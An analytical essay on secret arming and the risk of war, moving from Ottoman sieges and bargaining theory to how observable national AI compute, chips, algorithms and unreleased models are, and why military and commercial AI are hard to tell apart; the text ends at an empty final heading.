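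In 1453 the Ottomans captured Constantinople, whose land walls no besieger had breached in a thousand years. Their guns were no better than western ones, but the Ottomans aimed several at a single point and fired almost continuously, so the defenders could not repair the walls. If disagreement about what cannon could do had been causing sieges, news of how Constantinople fell should have led more defenders to surrender on terms.

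News travelled slowly, so places near Constantinople learned the details first. Tchaouchev collected 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, each confirmed by at least two sources, and assigned them to Catholic dioceses. He used the cost of travelling from Constantinople to each diocese to estimate how soon the news would have arrived. He then compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between places and changes that affected all of them equally.

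In the five years after 1453, a diocese one standard deviation closer to Constantinople in travel cost had 94 per cent fewer sieges, or about 0.9 fewer in all. Over ten years it had 80 per cent fewer, or about one fewer in all. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Judging by the standard errors, the true five-year reduction could be as small as a third, and the ten-year reduction could just possibly be zero.

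Sieges became rarer near Constantinople after 1453, but wars did not. Tchaouchev uses this to reject a rival explanation, that Christian rulers near the Ottomans stopped fighting each other to face a common enemy. He suggests that defenders who no longer trusted their walls had reason to meet attackers in open battle, where cannon were less useful. If so, some disputes that would once have led to sieges led to battles rather than settlements. The study is therefore better evidence that shared knowledge changes how armies fight than that it prevents wars.

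French armies had also used cannon successfully in Normandy and Gascony between 1449 and 1453, but places near those campaigns did not have fewer sieges afterwards. Tchaouchev replies that the castles there were less impressive, and that the English had taken several of them thirty years earlier by older methods. This is plausible, but a skeptic could count the French campaigns as a failed test of the theory.

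The cannon created uncertainty because commanders judged the value of the new technology differently, not because anyone had hidden it. Tchaouchev gives three reasons why governments might judge a new weapon differently: testing is difficult, armies develop different tactics for the same equipment, and branches of the armed forces promote or belittle weapons to protect their budgets. Only the development of tactics resembles hidden investment, because an army can keep its tactics secret.

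### Whether the theory can tell war from peace

Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that researchers can predict which crises will become wars little better than by chance, because they cannot see beforehand what the two sides are hiding from each other. If something visible made war more likely, governments would see it too, and would adjust their offers until it no longer did. The remaining causes of war would be unpredictable, like movements in share prices. Among states that met all the conditions for war, he expected about half to fight.

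In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100, and each would win a war half the time. War would cost the first state $20, and it knows only that war would cost the second state something between zero and a known maximum. Gartzke concludes that the first state's best demand is the one an average rival would just accept, so half of all rivals refuse. But he overlooks the first state's own cost of war.

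With a maximum of $50, a demand of $75 leads to war half the time and gives the first state $52.50 on average. A demand of $65 leads to war 30 per cent of the time and gives the first state $54.50 on average. With a maximum of $30, its best demand is $55, which leads to war 17 per cent of the time. With a maximum of $20, its best demand is $50, and there is no war.

The chance of war rises with the uncertainty of the state making the demand, even though that state knows how uncertain it is and chooses the best demand. Governments adjust their offers to what they know, but the best offer may still carry a risk of war, and researchers can sometimes measure the things that determine the size of that risk. Gartzke himself allows for this when he says that theory can distinguish pairs of states that differ systematically in how uncertain they are about each other.

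Gartzke's argument about single cases is stronger. The same conditions can produce either war or peace, so a war such as the one in Iraq can't confirm the theory, and a crisis that ended peacefully can't refute it. He concludes that researchers need large samples that include crises without wars. Hidden arming makes such samples more important, because in the worked example even someone who knew every cost and every chance of victory could not tell whether the state had armed.

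### Why some wars last

Secrecy about arms can start a war but should not keep it going for long, because fighting reveals who is stronger. In the worked example of secret arming, the watching state learns that its rival has armed even before the fighting, because an unarmed rival would have accepted its offer of 0.2. It would then offer 0.5, which would secure peace, but the example allows it only one offer. On its own, the example can explain how a war starts but not why it lasts for years.

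One reply is that governments keep investing during a war. They can secretly develop new weapons or train new units, so new secrets form even as battles reveal old ones. This is a natural extension of the theory, and it fits wars of rapid innovation better than long wars in which little changes.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model another way that conflict can last, in which governments observe each other's actions imperfectly. Each of two governments would prefer peace but fears that the other always chooses conflict. Each may misread what the other does, and neither knows when the other has misread its own behaviour. A single mistake can begin a long spiral of hostility, which may become permanent or may end and start again later. Conflict between governments that both want peace can remain fairly likely even when mistakes become very rare. This theoretical result explains how hostility can outlast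 the misreading that began it, but it is not evidence about actual long wars.

The main rival explanation is the commitment problem. A state that fights to stop another from rising cannot safely settle while the other could still recover, so the war may be long even if neither side has secrets. But as Gartzke points out, the commitment problem does not easily explain how such wars end. If the attacker cripples its rival, the rival has reason to fear that the attacker will exploit its new advantage, and again neither can credibly promise restraint. He infers that such wars go on until one side is exhausted, and that governments therefore avoid them in all but extreme cases. He does not count wars to show that they are rare.

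*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) explains both the start and the length of wars by a mismatch between political and military power. Political power determines what a group can get without fighting, and military power determines what it can take by force. A group with a strong army but little political influence has a reason to fight. Fighting also changes both kinds of power, so each side must consider how a war will affect its later position.

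These accounts can all be true of different wars, or of different years in the same war. If private information matters mainly at the start of a war, hidden arming may still cause many wars, but it probably explains less of the total death toll, since long wars tend to kill more people.

### When states choose the uncertainty

If governments create the uncertainty themselves, comparing uncertain rivals with well-informed ones may give the wrong answer, because the costs of arms and war affect both how uncertain a rival is and how likely the states are to fight. The table shows three changes from the earlier numerical examples. A rival is most uncertain when the chance that a state has armed is one half.

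| Change | Chance that a state arms | Rival's uncertainty | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state can arm, and the cost of arming doubles | stays at 60% | unchanged | rises from 20% to 40% |
| One state can arm, and war costs each side half as much | rises from 60% to 75% | falls | rises from 20% to 25% |
| Both states can arm, and the cost of arming rises slightly | falls from 55% to 50% | rises | falls from 30% to 25% |

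Hidden arming causes every war in these examples, yet war becomes more likely when uncertainty stays the same or falls, and less likely when it rises. A weak or negative correlation between uncertainty and war would therefore not refute the theory, and a positive one would not confirm it.

The best reply is to look for changes in uncertainty that the states involved did not choose. Distance from Constantinople is a good example, because no Italian town chose how soon it would hear about Ottoman tactics. But the more clearly a change in uncertainty comes from outside, the less it resembles uncertainty that a government created by arming in secret.

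Changes in how well states can see each other's arms might offer a better test, such as the spread of reconnaissance satellites, which made large weapons harder to hide. In the worked example, making arms fully visible ends the risk of war but raises the chance of arming from 60 to 100 per cent. In the preventive war model, good enough detection ends both war and arming. A researcher could check whether either pattern appeared after satellites spread. A laboratory experiment could go further by letting some players arm in secret and assigning others the same strengths at random.

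### What secrecy and disagreement show

Meirowitz and Sartori support their theory by noting that states spend heavily on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger. Both facts are consistent with hidden arming, but neither is strong evidence for it.

In the worked example, the arming state gains nothing from secrecy, because it ends up with 0.4 whether its arms are hidden or visible. Secrecy may be worth more under other kinds of bargaining, and it is worth more when weapons take time to build. In the two-period example of preventive war, with a detection probability of one half, a state that invests and is not detected escapes attack 37 per cent of the time. Staying undetected is therefore worth 0.1 to it, twice the cost of the programme.

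States also have reasons for secrecy besides keeping a rival uncertain during negotiations. The United States, for example, hid its ability to track Soviet submarines because the Soviets could have defeated it by building quieter ones. A government with that motive would spend heavily on secrecy even if it never expected to bargain with its rival.

Disagreement about strength fits the theory more closely. In the worked example, the watching state puts its rival's chance of victory at 48 per cent, while the rival knows whether it is 30 or 60. But overconfidence, honest differences of opinion about a new weapon, and secrets that a government did not choose would also produce disagreement.

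Individual disagreements are more informative than how often disagreements occur. Russia's misjudgement of Japan in 1904 fits hidden investment fairly well, because Russian leaders missed the result of Japan's deliberate army reform. France's misjudgement of Germany in 1940 fits badly, because French officers seem to have known that Germany had changed its tank tactics. Tchaouchev recounts that they still expected German tanks to advance slowly, because their own army used tanks to support infantry, and they thought France would have time to mobilise.

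## Which parts of a country's AI investment a rival can observe

A country that wants stronger AI systems needs compute (the hardware and processing time that train and run them), algorithms (the methods that get more ability out of the same hardware), and people who can invent those methods. The models of hidden arming fit spending on algorithms much better than spending on compute, because a large data centre shows up in satellite photographs, while a new training method may exist only as code on a company's servers.

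Most public estimates of a country's AI investment come from researchers who rely on commercial satellites, company statements and official records. Intelligence services also have spies, intercepted messages and better cameras. A capable government therefore probably knows more than what is published, though outsiders can't say how much more.

### Large data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site in November 2026. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824.

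Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates most of these figures from outside. Its analysts usually learn of a site from the news or a company announcement, then find it in satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment normally stands around the buildings or on their roofs, which helps to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and infer how much power the hardware inside can use. They then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its supporting equipment, to estimate the number of chips.

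The method has done well where Epoch could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. At Abilene, estimates from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. But the analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that about 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin of error, New Carlisle's capacity could easily be anywhere between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, so Colossus 2 may in fact be the larger site.

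Power is a poor guide to compute unless the analyst also knows which chips a data centre uses. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its computing capacity at only 7 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts Google's whole Omaha site at about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had the same mix of chips as Omaha would estimate its capacity at 143,000 H100-equivalents.

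A foreign government can see a large data centre well before it opens. Satellites show the land clearing, then the roofs, then the cooling equipment. Epoch already lists sites due for completion in 2028. The largest is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with a planned capacity of 2,263 megawatts. For buildings of this size, the detection probability in the preventive war model must be close to one. A rival can also roughly estimate their cost. At Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, the New Carlisle data centre has cost about $39 billion so far.

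Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the true share could plausibly range from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most planned to draw less than 100 megawatts, so the missing sites are not necessarily secret. Still, with a range that wide, Epoch can't rule out a great deal of unrecorded compute.

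A rival can also learn more from open sources about the United States than about other countries. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are American, partly because American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. However, in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, a news report from October 2025, five elected officials in different counties said that secrecy agreements with companies stopped them from sharing information with their constituents. Such agreements can hide a project's terms or the company behind it from local people, but they do much less to hide the building from a foreign satellite.

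A photograph of a site does not identify its user. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative", and AI companies' deals to rent capacity from cloud providers are often secret. It is even harder to tell whether a user is military or civilian.

### Smuggled chips and national totals

Chips are much easier to hide than the buildings that hold them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought them in through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

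To estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, Epoch first added up public allegations. The largest is an American indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch then had to guess what share of all smuggling had become public. It thought 25 per cent most likely and anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

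An estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China depends more on the guessed share that investigators have found than on the cases themselves. Suppose that 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China. The total would be 250,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of the smuggling, but 2 million if they had found 10 per cent.

Epoch checked its figure of 530,000, which came from the allegations, by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each might sell. This gave a median of 700,000. Other analysts have reached similar figures. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement is weaker evidence because these estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure,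 and Epoch's check uses part of the same model.

Trade records offer more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two customs services can also record the same legitimate shipment differently.

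Even Nvidia and its regulator have publicly disagreed about whether AI chips are being diverted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. Nvidia has an interest in denying diversion because it sells the chips.

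Most of this knowledge also comes late. The US government announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but penalties come after the shipments. Epoch published its estimate for 2025 in April 2026. In the preventive war model, information that arrives after the capability is ready can't deter the investment. Smugglers are mainly avoiding export controls and may not care whether a rival government misjudges China's strength, but the effect on that government's estimate is the same as if they meant to mislead it.

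ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total counts legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A colleague of the author also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work. ChinaTalk describes this second method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork, and the colleague already knew the first estimate.

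The United States is clearly ahead of China in AI compute, though the wide range of estimates leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Even the top of the range for China, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, would be about a quarter of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. Using customs records, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

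Official figures cannot replace outside estimates of a country's AI capacity. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and a non-profit group, gives China's national target as 105 exaflops of AI computing by 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Strider counted more than 750 exaflops in projected capacity. Some of the difference must be plans that companies have not carried out, so the figures do not show that China has a hidden stockpile seven times the declared one.

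Analysts can sometimes estimate an upper limit on a rival's AI compute even when they cannot observe everything that goes into it. Huawei's AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that China produces in small amounts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 without foreign memory. It also estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A rival that knows this could misjudge the amount of smuggling by a wide margin without being far wrong about Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's.

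### Whether a large site could stay secret

Data centres are "costly to conceal", as Brookings puts it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a June 2025 study of how states could check each other's promises, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. It also cites an estimate that the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence service to examine one by one. Images alone may not distinguish a data centre from other construction, so the study suggests combining them with analysis of power grids and information from spies and whistleblowers.

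*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists infrared images and the records of companies that supply specialised equipment as ways to detect AI sites. It notes that these methods would work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security, and that developers are getting better at training AI across many smaller clusters. When training is spread out this way, the size of any one building is a weaker indicator of what a country can do.

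Better chips make compute easier to hide every year. The June 2025 study estimates that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the work of 100,000 H100s would need about 50 megawatts with chips two years newer, and 32 with chips three years newer. Epoch expects Google's Omaha site to have about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt by late 2028. Epoch finds data centres below 100 megawatts hard to spot, and at that density a site just under this size could hold almost three times as much compute as Horinger holds today.

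The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they agreed to regulate AI together (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Very few companies design or make these chips, so inspectors could trace most of them through customer records. The forecasters think a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

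That figure assumes a deal in which both governments open their records and admit auditors. Without one, a watching state would miss more. Epoch's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China already made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and no foreign government has published a list of where those chips are. The scenario also forecasts that hiding will get easier as algorithms improve, until a dangerous system needs no more hardware than a university might own.

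Some of the tools needed to verify an AI agreement do not yet exist. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry develop verification technology together and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's consent. Satellite monitoring is more developed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, whose accuracy varies.

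A very large secret site therefore seems unlikely, at least where other governments are already looking. A secret reserve of chips amounting to a few per cent of the world's stock is much more plausible.

### Algorithms

Two countries with identical data centres can have very different AI if one has better methods. Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs to train a model to the same level of ability. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Their range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50, which means a year's work on algorithms is equivalent to a fifty-fold increase in hardware.

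A country's secret lead is probably worth far less than this range suggests, because the range reflects outsiders' uncertainty about the whole field's progress, most of which reaches everyone sooner or later. Suppose a country's laboratories are three months ahead because of secret methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lead is equivalent to having 1.6 times as much compute, which is not much more than the normal error in Epoch's estimate of a site's power. A six-month lead is equivalent to 2.4 times as much. If methods improve fiftyfold a year, the same leads are equivalent to 2.7 and 7 times as much, which would matter a great deal to a rival that had counted only the chips.

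If compute is the main investment and secret methods add only a little to it, AI resembles the version of the arming example where only a cheap last step was secret and war was less likely. But if secret methods can multiply the value of the hardware several times over, the hardware that rivals can see may matter less than the methods.

AI companies used to publish much more about their models. OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published work on how a model's ability depends on compute, data and design. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for a return to that practice and urges employees to press their companies for it, which suggests how far publication has declined. Companies presumably publish less mainly for commercial reasons, but foreign governments lose the information too.

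### People

A rival can judge how many able researchers a country has and which laboratories they are joining. Papers name researchers and their employers, companies advertise for the skills they need, and governments know who enters and leaves their own territory. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells threat intelligence, considered talent alongside funding, compute and model performance, and judged China unlikely to gain a lasting lead over the United States by 2030.

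It is much harder to learn what those people are working on now. A researcher who joins a private or military laboratory may stop publishing, leaving only past interests and a current employer on the public record. A sudden stop in publication can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He correctly inferred that this pointed to secret work on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

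A halt in publication is weaker evidence of a weapons programme in AI than it was in nuclear fission. Fission was a small field whose leading scientists had published freely, and they had little commercial reason to stop. AI companies have many commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so a rival that treated every unpublished method as a sign of a weapons programme would often be wrong. The number of people working on AI is also a poor guide to results, because a small team with a good idea may matter more than a thousand ordinary engineers.

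### Models that stay inside the company

Once a company sells access to a model, a foreign government can usually find a way to test it. Before that, only the company knows how good it is. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the strongest existing model was well ahead of any the public could use. A company can also keep a model for its own use, restrict it to a few customers or decide it is too dangerous to release.

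A gap of this kind resembles hidden arming more than anything in a data centre does. A rival may know the size of the site and the number of chips without knowing that the training run succeeded. The gap is also unlikely to stay the same, so the rival can't just add seven months to whatever it sees. A government that expects a crisis might ask its companies to hold back their best systems, and from outside this would look like an ordinary delay.

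A late release does not always hide strength. Companies also delay models that disappoint them, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart.

### How secrets get out

Companies want customers, so they release models and publish their scores on public tests, which makes concealment harder. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run and study. The best open-weight models have been only a few months behind the leaders, which suggests that other developers usually copy or independently discover the methods behind a released model before long. This short gap is much weaker evidence about methods that a laboratory has used only in models it has not released.

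Employees take what they know with them when they change jobs, and some talk. In 2026 a transcript leaked from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with claims about how well Huawei's hardware compares with Nvidia's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham tested these claims against technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. He also examined a claim by Meituan, another Chinese firm, that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A rival government would need to investigate leaked claims in the same way, because the speaker may be boasting or misinformed, and companies that rely on domestic chips have reason to praise them.

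A rival can learn about a country's AI investment most directly by theft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (April 2025) describes a report of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Shared buildings create further opportunities, because a company could be training its best model next to a foreign tenant. According to Lawfare, several companies lease space side by side in more than 90 per cent of public data centres, which hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Rivals can also obtain secrets through ordinary business. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, admitted in a 2025 plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university.

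A state that steals an algorithm learns that its rival has a capability and also acquires that capability, whereas a spy who photographs a missile gets only the knowledge. Theft of algorithms therefore tends to narrow the difference in strength that a secret would have created. But the victim may not know about the theft, and in the arming example, a spy whom the rival did not suspect made war more likely.

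The table lists inputs from easiest to hardest to observe. The order is approximate, and a government with a well-placed spy could find some of the later inputs easier to observe than earlier ones.

| Input | What a rival can observe | Error or delay in public estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large data centres | location, progress of construction, power | power usually within a factor of 1.4 (November 2026); visible long before completion |
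| Released models | ability, through testing; the parameters of open-weight models | small for ability; nothing before release |
| Domestic chip production | limits set by supplies of memory and equipment | Huawei under 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 (September 2026) |
| A country's total compute | imports, production and rented capacity | for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents |
| People | who works where, and what they used to publish | little about current projects |
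| Smuggled chips | prosecutions, trade records, dealers | for China, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (April 2026) |
| Algorithms | papers, open-weight models, leaks | progress of 1 to 50 times a year across the field (December 2025) |
| Unreleased models | leaks, theft, later announcements | often nothing until release |

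## Why commercial and military AI investment are hard to tell apart

A government can hide an investment by keeping it out of sight, or by making it openly when outsiders cannot tell what it is for. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips run a customer chatbot or software for planning air strikes. Analysts call a technology dual-use when it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

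A state can see a rival's dual-use spending and remain almost as uncertain about its purpose as if the spending were hidden. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a military AI programme. Any state with such a programme would build large data centres, but 95 per cent of states without one would also build them, for their companies. Seeing a data centre therefore raises the estimate only to 21 per cent. A hardened missile silo would be much stronger evidence of a nuclear missile force. Suppose 90 per cent of states with such a force would build one, compared with 1 per cent of other states. Seeing a silo would then raise an initial estimate of 20 per cent to 96 per cent.

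The relevant probability in the preventive war model is the chance that a state learns its rival is arming. A state that sees every data centre its rival builds but learns nothing about their purpose is in the same position as one that sees nothing. In the earlier example, such a state would attack 81 per cent of the time.

A state can at least use its rival's visible spending to set an upper limit on the rival's military AI investment. If the rival has few chips, the military part of its AI industry must be small too.

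### What makes a military technology recognisable

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have limited some dual-use weapons by treaty but not others. They start with distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are built and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other.

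Military and civilian long-range rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed the differences between the rockets.

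The other scale is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It determines how much inspectors would learn about things the treaty does not cover. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely to tell which it is making. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector in the plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why many states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

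| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Range of uses | Result for arms control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range rockets after 1970 | easy | narrow | limits, at first without inspections |
| Warships | easy | wide | limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | hard | narrow | treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Spacecraft after 1970 | hard | wide | talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
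| AI | hard | wide | Vaynman and Volpe expect failure |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and commercial uses are hard to tell apart. Checking compliance with an arms control agreement on such a technology would take close inspection, which would expose too much other information. They found five cases of this kind. Only biological weapons produced a treaty, and it has no system for verifying compliance.

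They expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of a military purpose would be hidden in a system's code, and a state that revealed its code might also expose other forces and products. This forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. Their data set covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, and AI often works that way.

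### Where the two uses of AI separate

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim, that civilian and military AI research are "completely inseparable". That is probably true of early research but too strong for a finished weapon. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea to each stage of developing a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

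Hickey rates military and commercial algorithms as very hard to tell apart, and data as hard. Compute is slightly easier, because field equipment needs durable, secure chips more than it needs the fastest ones. But militaries can use ordinary commercial chips to analyse intelligence or design weapons. Once a company has trained a model, fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised data set) can cheaply adapt it to a military task. For example, a model that has learned to recognise objects could learn to spot missile movements.

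Commercial and military investment become easy to tell apart when the model goes into military hardware, which has a visible form and is expensive to convert. Hickey recounts that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying Aegis, an American missile defence system, in the Black Sea because it would have been little use against Russian missiles. The system's limits made it believable that its purpose was narrow. A more general system would be less reassuring, although the range of its interceptors would still limit what it could do.

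### American contracts and Chinese policy

The United States buys much of its military AI from companies that sell to the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each award was worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to run their AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) lists all eight. The stated purposes were to combine data, improve commanders' decisions and give them a clearer picture of events. Tech Observer reported that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had already used the department's generative AI platform.

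Anthropic was not among the eight. In February 2026 it had refused to drop restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the company has asked for a rehearing. So a rival can't count every American AI company as part of the country's armed forces. But Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon only briefly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also describes early deployments of other leading models tuned for military use. If the Pentagon kept to that timetable, it replaced a major supplier about five months after the May agreements. This suggests that conversion is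 fast for office and intelligence work, though not for weapons.

China's government has encouraged the overlap. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy, formerly called civil-military fusion, of developing dual-use infrastructure and sharing resources between the armed forces, civilian government, research institutes and companies. The paper refers readers to the US State Department's interpretation of the policy, which is a rival's account and may overstate how well the policy works. Worries about the policy nevertheless helped prompt American sanctions in 2020 and 2021. When a state announces such a policy, its rivals can reasonably suspect any of its large technology companies of doing military work.

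Private investment in AI is far larger than these contracts. The four American awards of 2025 were worth at most $800 million together. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, about a hundred times as much. A rival watching total AI investment would therefore see mostly commercial money, and could easily miss a change of a few billion dollars in the military part. These figures don't give the private share of all AI spending, because the Pentagon has other AI budgets and some of them are secret.

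### What customers do to the arming models

Commercial sales help pay for a capability that may later have military uses. How this affects the risk of war depends on whether the capability is ready before the rival can respond.

In the worked example of secret arming, the weapons cost 0.1 and are ready when the two states bargain. Suppose customers pay half of that, whether or not there is a war. The arming state still arms 60 per cent of the time, but the watching state makes the generous offer more often, and the chance of war falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If customers pay for everything, the state always arms, the watching state assumes it has, and there is no war. The arming state then gets better terms because of an investment it would have made anyway.

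Customers can also lead a state to buy arms that would otherwise be too expensive. In the same example, a state would never buy arms that cost 0.4. If customers paid half, it would buy them 60 per cent of the time, and the chance of war would rise from 0 to 40 per cent.

Commercial sales are more dangerous when the capability takes time to build. In the two-period example of preventive war, a programme costs 0.05 and the watching state detects half of all programmes. If customers pay half the cost, the chance of war rises from 79 to 89 per cent, because the arming state will invest even when it is less likely to escape attack. The sales also raise the detection probability needed to deter the programme from about 0.82 to about 0.91.

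If the programme earns back its whole cost before any attack could come, the threat of attack no longer deters it, even when the watching state can see everything. The arming state invests, and the watching state attacks because it would lose more from the shift in power than from a war. War is certain in this case because a settlement is assumed to leave the arming state no better off than fighting would. A real government would have much more to lose from war, but a threat probably does deter an investment less when the investment already pays for itself.

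A state can also become stronger without deciding to arm. Economic growth seldom shifts power quickly, but AI may be an exception if companies' spending produces abilities that an army can adopt within months. What stays hidden from rivals is then whether the government chooses to convert what its companies have built to military use. If conversion adds little to the strength rivals can already see, a large commercial industry may reduce what is hidden and make war less likely, as in the version of the worked example where only a cheap last step was hidden.

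### Whether this makes war more likely

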